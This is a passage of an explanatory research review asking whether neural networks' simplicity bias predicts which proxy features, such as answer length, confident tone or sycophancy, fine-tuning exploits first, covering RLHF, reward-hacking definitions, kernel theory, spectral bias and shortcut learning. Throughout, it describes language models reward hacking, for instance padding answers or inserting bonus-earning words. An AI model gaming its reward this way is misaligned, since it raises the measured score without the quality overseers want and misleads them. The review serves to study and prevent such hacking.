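# Does simplicity bias predict which proxy features fine-tuning exploits first?

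## What is the question, and how does fine-tuning work?

Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a language model, which at first only predicts text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Developers usually cannot write down what makes an answer good, so they train on a proxy, such as people's choices between answers, another network's scores, or an automatic test. Proxies also reward some features that don't make an answer good, and models tend to learn to exploit them. A developer who knew which feature a model would exploit first could watch for it or stop the proxy from rewarding it. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns before complex ones, is one possible basis for predicting this. If it holds in fine-tuning, a model should pick up simple signs of a good answer, such as length or a confident tone, before it gets better at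 the task.

### A model that learned to write longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give more helpful answers, using three public datasets that record which of two answers is better. Reward and answer length both rose on all three. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human ratings, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), although nobody had asked for longer answers. In the data, the longer answer won somewhat more often than the shorter one, and the network that computed the reward had learned this pattern.

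Helpfulness is the target feature here, the property the developers want to teach. Length is a proxy feature, which earns reward because it correlates with the target in the training data. There are usually several proxies at once. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) name wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which is going along with whatever the user believes, in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*.

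Shortcut learning means relying on a proxy feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when that correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images of the same kind. When they changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify by location rather than shape.

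Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without raising, or while lowering, what the reward was there to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this formal. A policy is the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ collects. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if some two policies exist that they rank in opposite order:

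$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose a robot's owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward. A pair of rewards is hackable if it ranks any two policies in opposite orders like this. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair avoids this only if one of the rewards is constant. However, a pair can be hackable even if training never finds the hack.

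*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and optimising the proxy must reduce the true reward below what that policy achieved. By this test, the longer answers are a hack only if they are worse than the old short ones. They may not be, since a longer answer may well contain more information. Under the broader definition, they are a hack if the reward rose and helpfulness did not.

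### The training steps

OpenAI's recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) has three steps, and most later methods vary one of them.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in OpenAI's case), and the model is trained to predict those answers token by token. This is imitation, with no reward. It determines how the model behaves at the start of the later steps, including the base rate of each behaviour, which is the share of outputs that show it before reinforcement learning begins.

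In the second step the developers build a scorer, the reward model. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to give each answer a single number such that the preferred answers get the higher ones. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

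$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded choices, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

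This loss depends only on the difference in scores, and any feature that helps predict the winner will lower it. A reward model that has learned nothing gives every pair even odds and has a loss of 0.693. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time on WebGPT. A network that used only length, and gave the longer answer a fixed lead of 0.23 points, would lower the loss to about 0.687. This gain is very small, but the loss has no term that distinguishes it from a gain through better judgement. The labels are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

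The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model is only accurate on answers like those it was trained on, and because the policy may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

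The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses as its starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The reference model's probabilities multiply the effect of the reward, so a feature's base rate matters even at the optimum. Suppose a feature earns a bonus of 0.5, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the feature doesn't otherwise affect the score. Its odds then rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A feature that began in 1% of answers ends up in 60% of them, and one that began in 0.01% ends up in about 1.5%. These figures assume perfect optimisation, and real runs may stop earlier. The formula also doesn't give the order in which features appear during training.

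Many recent systems run the third step with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's score becomes an advantage relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek used groups of 64 answers. If the reward is 1 for answers with some feature and 0 otherwise, and only one of the 64 has it, that answer gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13. If no answer has the feature, all the scores are equal and the group provides no training signal. When the feature appears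 in one answer in a thousand, this happens in about 94% of groups.

Instead of a reward model, a language model can assign the score using written criteria, or a program can assign it by running tests on code or checking a final number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that such checks also have a flaw, because they reward a correct final answer however the model got there.

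Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Training with a Bradley-Terry loss then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

### Detecting a feature and producing it

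When fine-tuning uses a reward model, a proxy feature has to be learned in two stages. First the reward model learns to score answers with the feature higher, and then the policy learns to produce it. In DPO, one network does both. A feature that is easy to learn in the first stage may not be easy to learn in the second.

An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect shows that a feature can be easy to detect but rarely appear in a model's answers. The model is asked to write a piece of prose under certain constraints, and it receives a hidden reward if its answer contains a particular word, such as "silver", that is unrelated to the task. A text search can detect the word without error, but a model writing about something else has little reason to use it, and training can't reward the word until the model does.

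Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the second stage directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with one judge that graded answers normally and another that added a fixed bonus whenever it found one chosen feature. They also asked the untrained model for each feature 300 times. It produced the specific words every time, phrases of blessing in 98.7% of trials and praise of its own answer in 95%, but a prescribed format in only 66%. The reward treated all four features the same way, adding the same bonus whenever the chosen feature was present.

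A policy may also fail to exploit a feature that it can produce on request. The researchers ran each of the four features on two datasets, and in two of the eight runs the policy never exploited the bonus. One of those runs rewarded blessing phrases on an instruction-following dataset, though the model could produce them almost perfectly when told to. The researchers suspect that such phrases are too rare there for training to encounter them often. If they are right, exploitation depends on how often the policy produces the feature unasked.

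*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that training is slow whenever the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. As the variance of those scores shrinks, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly.

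The prediction that fine-tuning exploits simple proxy features first is therefore ambiguous, because "simple" can mean easy for the scorer to detect or easy for the policy to produce. Length is simple in both senses, since a network can easily detect how long an answer is and a language model can easily keep writing. This makes length the most familiar example, but a rather poor test of which kind of simplicity matters.

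### Four claims

The idea that simplicity predicts reward hacks bundles together four claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The network learns the proxy feature before the target feature. To check, researchers save checkpoints (copies of the network) throughout training and measure both features in each. The claim is false if the target improves first, or if the two improve together. The measurement is awkward, because length comes in tokens and correctness in percentages, and "learned" needs a threshold for each.

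2. The trained model relies on the proxy feature. The test is to break the correlation, for instance with pairs in which the shorter answer is the better one. If the model does just as well on those, it does not rely on length. Fresh data from the same source cannot settle the matter, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, because there the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers.

3. Someone can know one or the other beforehand. This fails if forecasts made before the run do no better than a trivial guess, such as "length always comes first". Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, set strict terms for a test of this kind. The forecaster may sample answers from the starting model and study other training runs, but sees no step of the run in question. What they forecast is the onset of hacking, which they define as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers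 hack. (Other studies draw the line elsewhere, so onsets are not comparable between them.) They found that the hacking rate at the start does not determine the onset by itself.

4. The knowledge helps to prevent the hack. This needs a comparison between runs that act on the forecast and runs that spend the same effort without it. The claim fails if both hack equally early and equally often, or if a different hack takes the place of the one that the developers blocked. Knowing the culprit is certainly not sufficient. Singhal and colleagues knew that it was length, and when they subtracted a penalty for it, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three datasets.

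Accurate predictions from simplicity bias would not show that simplicity was the reason fine-tuning exploited some proxy features first. Counting how often the starting model shows each behaviour might predict well too, without any theory of what is simple for a network. Simplicity bias has to give better predictions than those counts, or at least improve the predictions when combined with them.

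Much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from finished models, which can't show the order in which they came to rely on different features. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers and tested them during training. Very early on, a model picked the preferred answer in 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter. With more data, the first figure held roughly steady, the second rose, and the link between the model's choices and length weakened. The last checkpoint alone would show a moderate dependence on length, but not whether that dependence had once been much stronger or had developed late in training.

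## Why do neural networks learn simple patterns first?

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, changes the weights a little at each step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It fits some patterns in far fewer steps than others. For a simplified network, one can calculate how many steps each pattern takes, and the calculation precisely defines "simple".

### How fast each pattern is learned

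Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. If the weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, the output is roughly linear in the change:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

A training step on one example also changes the output on others. The neural tangent kernel measures by how much:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

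With $n$ training examples, $K$ is an $n \times n$ matrix. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the learning rate is $\eta$, and $e$ is the list of errors on the training examples (label minus output). One step changes the errors by $-\eta K e$, so over many small steps

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta K e.$$

The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $K$ are patterns of output across the training set that a step rescales without mixing them with one another, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives the amount of rescaling. If $e_i$ is the part of the error that lies along $u_i$, then

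$$e_i(t) = e_i(0)\, e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}.$$

Networks therefore learn patterns with large eigenvalues quickly and patterns with small ones slowly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves this for very wide two-layer networks trained in discrete steps, where each part of the error is multiplied by $1-\eta\lambda_i$ per step.

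Suppose the labels are $0.6u_1 + 0.8u_2$, with $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the network's output starts at zero. After 50 steps, the error along $u_1$ has shrunk to $e^{-5}$ of its starting value, so about 99% of that part is learned. The error along $u_2$ has shrunk to $e^{-0.05}$ of its starting value, so only about 5% of that part is learned, although $u_2$ makes up more of the label. The total squared error has fallen from 1 to 0.58. Learning 99% of the $u_2$ part takes about 4,600 steps, compared with 46 for $u_1$.

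The network eventually learns both parts completely, so the order in which it learns them affects the finished model only if training stops early. The threshold for "learned" also matters. If the $u_1$ part had a size of 0.05 and $u_2$ made up nearly all of the label, the network would still have learned 99% of the first and 5% of the second after 50 steps, but each would have contributed about 0.05 to the output.

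A pattern has a large eigenvalue, and is simple for this network, if it gives similar outputs for inputs on which the network's gradients are similar. For example, suppose two similar inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. The pattern that gives both the same output has an eigenvalue of 1.99, and the pattern that gives them opposite outputs has an eigenvalue of 0.01. A training step on either input also helps with the other if their labels agree, but the two steps nearly cancel if the labels disagree, which makes learning 199 times slower.

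Patterns that are simple in this sense can also be correct. Arora and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so much of the target is quick to learn. Random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors, which explains why networks take longer to fit them. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) reports the same kind of alignment across several datasets and in convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

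### Spectral bias

The two-input example suggests that a network should be slow to learn any function that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs. Mathematicians describe such changes by splitting the function into waves of different frequencies. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the low-frequency, or slowly oscillating, waves first.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) connects the bias toward simple patterns to the neural tangent kernel. It shows that wide networks learn smoother patterns more easily when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. For functions of a single variable, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives a learning time that grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave of frequency 50 should take 100 times as long to learn as one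 of frequency 5.

The best-known experiments are by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, and tracked how much of each wave it had learned. The network learned the lower frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest and fitting it would have reduced the loss far more. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a network needs large weights to produce rapid changes, and weights grow only gradually during training.

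They then trained the network on two classes of MNIST digits after adding a wave to the labels as noise. Slow waves lowered the network's best score on clean labels, but fast waves hardly affected it. When the noise was fast, the network fitted the true labels early in training, before it fitted the noise. In a related run, this happened at around step 200. Stopping training at that point would avoid fast noise but not slow noise, which the network learns as early as the real pattern. A simple proxy feature would behave like slow noise, so stopping early would not remove it.

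Rahaman and colleagues also placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained the network to fit a signal that oscillated along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned the high frequencies, even though only the layout of the inputs changed and the signal along the curve stayed the same. On a curve with many petals, a function that varies slowly across the plane can still vary quickly along the curve.

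These are small networks on artificial tasks, but *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class, so the better classifiers were not simply smoother.

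### From linear classifiers to complex ones

Frequency is hard to measure when the inputs have thousands of dimensions, so other researchers compare a network in training with simpler models. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier can account for. A linear classifier adds up the inputs with fixed weights and checks whether the total is positive. If $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's and $Y$ the label, their measure is

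$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L).$$

Here $I(F;Y)$ is the information the network's prediction gives about the label, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is the information it adds once the linear classifier's prediction is known.

In one experiment, a network learned to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network first matched a linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels. An equally informative random classifier accounted for only 31%, so the overlap did not arise merely because both were often right. The network later outperformed the linear classifier but retained the information they shared, even after it had fitted every training example.

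This retention suggests that what a network learns early stays in the finished model, though the experiment included no images where the linear pattern fails to predict the label.

Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 18-layer network and simpler networks of two, four and six layers. The same sequence appeared, but less cleanly for the deeper ones. The six-layer network accounted for 72% of the larger network's information, compared with 40% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. They acknowledge that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity, and that the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because a forecaster needs to know the right measure before training starts.

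#### When strength matters more than simplicity

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so it can only compute linear functions. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues worked out exactly how such a network learns. If it starts with small weights, it learns the most relevant directions of its target first, as Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) recount in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

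A two-layer case shows why. Suppose the data contain a link of strength $s$ between some input direction and the output, and the network has so far learned a link of strength $a$. The learned strength is the product of one weight in each layer. If the two weights start equal, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2\eta\, a\,(s-a).$$

Because $a$ appears on the right-hand side, a link that the network has barely learned grows slowly. It stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting value of 0.001, a link of strength 1 is half learned after about 35 steps. By then, a link of strength 0.25 has reached only 2% of its final value, and it is half learned after about 110 steps.

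In the kernel calculation, the size of a pattern in the labels did not affect how quickly the network learned a given fraction of it. Here, the network learns larger patterns faster, so it learns the stronger of the two links first even though both are linear and equally simple. A model that learns length before correctness could do so because length is simpler or because the reward depends on it more strongly. A fair test of simplicity therefore has to make the two features equally predictive.

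Some nonlinear networks also learn in stages. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proves that, for a class of functions, a two-layer network learns the relevant inputs one after another. It moves from one saddle (a region where the loss is nearly flat but not at its minimum) to the next. A network may therefore learn a feature suddenly after many steps without progress on it.

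#### Averages before details

Another way to define simplicity is by the statistics of the data. The mean of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the covariance between two pixels is second-order, and relationships among three or more pixels are higher-order. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that networks learn to use these statistics in that order.

To test this, they made copies of CIFAR-10 that kept only some of its statistics. One copy replaced each class with random images that matched its mean and covariance but had no other structure. They trained one network on this copy and an identical one on the real images, then tested both on real images. The two were equally accurate for about the first 50 steps. With two more realistic copies made by image generators, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Up to those points, the network trained on real images had gained no accuracy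 from the detail that the copies lacked.

They also analysed a single artificial neuron, which can only draw a straight boundary between two classes. During training, the boundary first depended on the class means, then on the covariances as well, and finally on higher-order statistics. The function stayed equally simple while the statistics it depended on became more complex. Evidence that networks learn simple functions first is therefore not necessarily evidence that they learn simple statistics first, or vice versa.

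Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the test in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, training networks on real images and testing them on edited ones. They edited images from one class so that the values of each pixel matched the distribution in another class. A dog edited to have the pixel values of goldfish still looks like a dog to a person. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign edited images to the class whose pixel values had been matched, most often around step 512. Later they stopped making this mistake.

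They extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences of tokens play the same role as means and covariances do for images. They tested Pythia, a family of small open language models, on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. The models first got better at predicting this text and then worse, as the image networks had. Later they improved again, because they had learned to pick up a text's patterns while reading it.

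More recent results on language models are consistent with this. *Position* (2026), an essay in favour of studying models during training, cites Michaelov and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words very early in training. It also cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that a part of the network devoted to word pairs forms early. Both results concern pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning.

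Another possible explanation for all these results, raised in the same essay, is that networks learn whatever occurs most often, and common patterns happen to be ones that simple statistics describe well. If so, counts of how often each feature occurs, the baseline that simplicity bias has to beat, may predict equally well which proxy features fine-tuning exploits first.

### Learning order and the volume of parameter space

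Some authors use "simplicity bias" to mean that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions. This claim does not concern the order in which a network learns patterns. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) studied which functions networks with random weights compute. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, and nearly all of them lack a short description. Yet most random settings of the weights produce functions that have a short description.

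*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites this result together with the work on learning order as evidence of a single simplicity bias, but each can hold without the other. An algorithm that draws random weights until the network fits the training data would usually end with a simple function, because most of the weight settings that fit would give simple functions. It would not learn any feature before another, since it keeps nothing from its failed attempts. In contrast, the linearised network above learns $u_1$ long before $u_2$ but eventually learns both in full.

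The volume argument is about which function a trained model ends up with when several fit the data. A developer cannot use it to decide what to look for at step 100 of training. Refinetti and colleagues also point out that Valle-Pérez and colleagues did not study how networks learn over time.

One of Rahaman and colleagues' experiments suggests a connection between how much of weight space produces a pattern and how early a network learns it. They randomly perturbed the weights of a network that had already learned a sum of waves. The high frequencies degraded much more than the low ones, which suggests that only a small region of weight space can produce the high ones. Gradient descent may take longer to reach small regions, but the volume argument does not establish this.

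### What pre-training changes

Most of these experiments start from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of text. Frequency is defined over the raw input, which for a language model is a sequence of tokens. Whether an answer sounds confident is an extremely complicated function of those tokens, since many wordings convey confidence and one "not" can reverse it. But a pre-trained model may already represent confidence in a form that fine-tuning can use almost immediately. As with the flower-shaped curve, the pattern is the same but the inputs are laid out differently.

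There is some evidence that pre-trained networks also learn simple patterns first. Refinetti and colleagues repeated their experiment with an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, and it still used means and covariances before higher-order statistics, though it learned faster. But they tested only one pre-trained network, and they measured simplicity by the statistics of pixels. The result doesn't show which of its learned concepts a language model would use first in fine-tuning.

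The kernel can account for pre-training better than frequency can, because its gradients can be taken at the pre-trained weights. Its eigenvectors then show what is simple for that model. This works only if the network behaves like its linearised version during fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions for that: the change in the output must be close to linear in the change in the weights, and the gradients must stay about the same as before fine-tuning.

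They tested RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, the kernel alone could reach at least 90% of real fine-tuning's performance, which they counted as comparable. On eight, training also met both conditions consistently, judged by thresholds they chose by hand.

The results depended on the prompt. For film reviews, Malladi and colleagues added "It was" and a blank for the model to fill with "great" or "terrible". With 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel 88.3%. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was little more than a colon, and fine-tuning reached 80.3% against 56.0% for the kernel. They attribute the difference to how much the model's weights have to change. A good prompt turns the task into something the model can almost do already, so small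 changes are enough. Their proof relies on the same idea, and assumes that an infinitely wide pre-trained model would solve the task perfectly before any fine-tuning.

Long reinforcement learning runs, which aim to change a model's behaviour considerably, are much less likely to meet that assumption. The theory also covers only the early part of training with Adam, the optimiser that most language models use. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) checks that the kernel stays nearly constant in the larger LLaMA-3-8B, but in a setting that concerns the model's output layer. Malladi and colleagues compared how well the kernel and the fine-tuned model performed, but did not test whether the model learned features in the order of their eigenvalues. They left the study of such biases in fine-tuning to future work.

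The change of loss function is a smaller obstacle, at least for reward models. When two answers have nearly equal scores, the Bradley-Terry loss is close to a squared loss with a quarter of the curvature. In a linearised reward model, each part of the error then shrinks roughly as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t/4}$, with the kernel computed from the difference between the two answers' gradients. The model learns the parts in the same order, but four times more slowly. Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory because the policy generates its own training examples, which change as it learns.

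Unlike a fixed kernel, a network can also change its features during training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, argue that each layer increases the weight of the features that most affect the output. In one experiment, they trained a network on 500 images of planes and 53 of trucks, with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100% training accuracy but only about 80% test accuracy. With further training, it gave more weight to the star, and test accuracy rose to over 99%. The network came to depend on the star late in training, even though to a person it is the simplest feature in the image.

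A forecaster therefore has to measure simplicity in the model at hand. In the linearised case, they can do this directly by computing $v^\top K v$, where $v$ is the vector of a feature's values on the training examples, scaled to length 1. This is an average of the eigenvalues of $K$, weighted by how much of the feature lies along each eigenvector. It gives the speed at which the model would begin to learn the feature if the labels followed that feature alone. A substitute that takes less compute is extractability, which is how easily a probe can read the feature from the pre-trained model.

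Such measurements need not favour the proxy. Harris and colleagues conjecture that a pre-trained model may already represent the intended behaviour so clearly that adopting it is the simplest way to fit the feedback, even when some of the feedback is wrong. They cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. But they also give sycophancy as an example of a simple, unwanted rule that greatly reduces the loss. If a model already represents correctness well, simplicity bias could predict that it will learn the target before the proxy.

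## When two features both predict the answer, which one does a network use?

To compare a simple feature with a complex one fairly, researchers need to know how well each predicts the label. They rarely know this for real data, so they build datasets in which they control how predictive each feature is.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In one of the paper's datasets, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. The simplest feature was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separated them. Each of the other 49 had values in five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating the classes took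 four cut-offs.

Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples breaks its link with the label, which shows whether a trained network relied on it. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's performance to chance, but shuffling all the complex features at once changed neither its predictions nor its confidence in them. This held even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

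The same happened with images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then changed the data so that the simple feature gave the right label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, with seven bands, was always right. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them.

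### Availability and predictivity

Counting straight pieces only works for features that someone has designed. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) instead measured how easily a probe could read each feature from an untrained network. The probe was a small linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations while the network stayed fixed. For images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture, colour was the easiest to read from two untrained image networks, followed by shape and then texture.

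They then trained the networks on data in which two of these features predicted the label equally well. Afterwards, colour was much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as before training. The less readable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to read than it had been in the untrained network.

In another experiment, the input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could compute. The other half carried a hard feature that required an "exclusive or", which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but it already relied more on the easy one when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

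Predictivity, which is how well a feature predicts the label, is therefore not enough to determine which feature a network uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the other factor availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. To vary the two separately, they started each example with two numbers, one for the target feature and one for the proxy. They multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to get the input. Scaling up the proxy's part made the proxy more available without changing how well it predicted the label.

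Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the proxy if it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore computed how much the best possible classifier relies on it, and counted only the excess:

$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. They still relied too much on the proxy when it was only 85% predictive but 64 times as strong in the input. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce it.

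They found the same effect in images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. An 18-layer image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger, even if it was less predictive than the square. This may be why image classifiers often rely on the background, which usually covers more of the picture than the object. If text works in a similar way, a tone that runs through a whole answer would be more available than an error in one line.

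### Gradient starvation

These experiments show which feature a network uses, but a network that has learned the proxy could still learn the target later. Gradient starvation is one explanation of why it might not. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a more general theory.

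Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the network's output is $f(x)$. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is positive if the network is right, and larger if it is more confident. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The influence of an example on the weights is proportional to the slope of this loss, whose size is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, the margin is about 0 and the slope is 0.5. If learning the proxy alone then raises the margin to 5, the slope falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The example still contains the target feature but now has very little influence on the weights. If the proxy works this well on every example, the network almost stops learning the target.

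Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the result with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network trained on the book can predict every move by finding the arrows, and once it does, it no longer makes the errors it would need to learn chess.

In the squared-error calculation in the previous section, each part of the error shrank at its own rate, whatever happened to the others. Under cross-entropy the parts affect one another. For a linearised network with two overlapping features, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that

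$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

where $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one. Making the stronger feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

The theorem describes the optimum of a loss that includes a penalty on large weights. In a linearised network this loss has only one optimum, so training would reach it regardless of the order in which the network learned the features. The theorem therefore does not prove that early learning causes later reliance. Early learning could still have a lasting effect if training stops before the optimum, or if the network is not close to linear.

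#### How predictive the proxy has to be

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, calculated how much an imperfect proxy slows the learning of the target. Suppose that the target always gives the right label and the proxy agrees with it in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. A network that uses only the proxy does best with a margin of $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ when the proxy is right, and minus that when it is wrong. The slope of the loss is then $1-\lambda$ on the examples where the proxy is right and $\lambda$ on the others. Its average is

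$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

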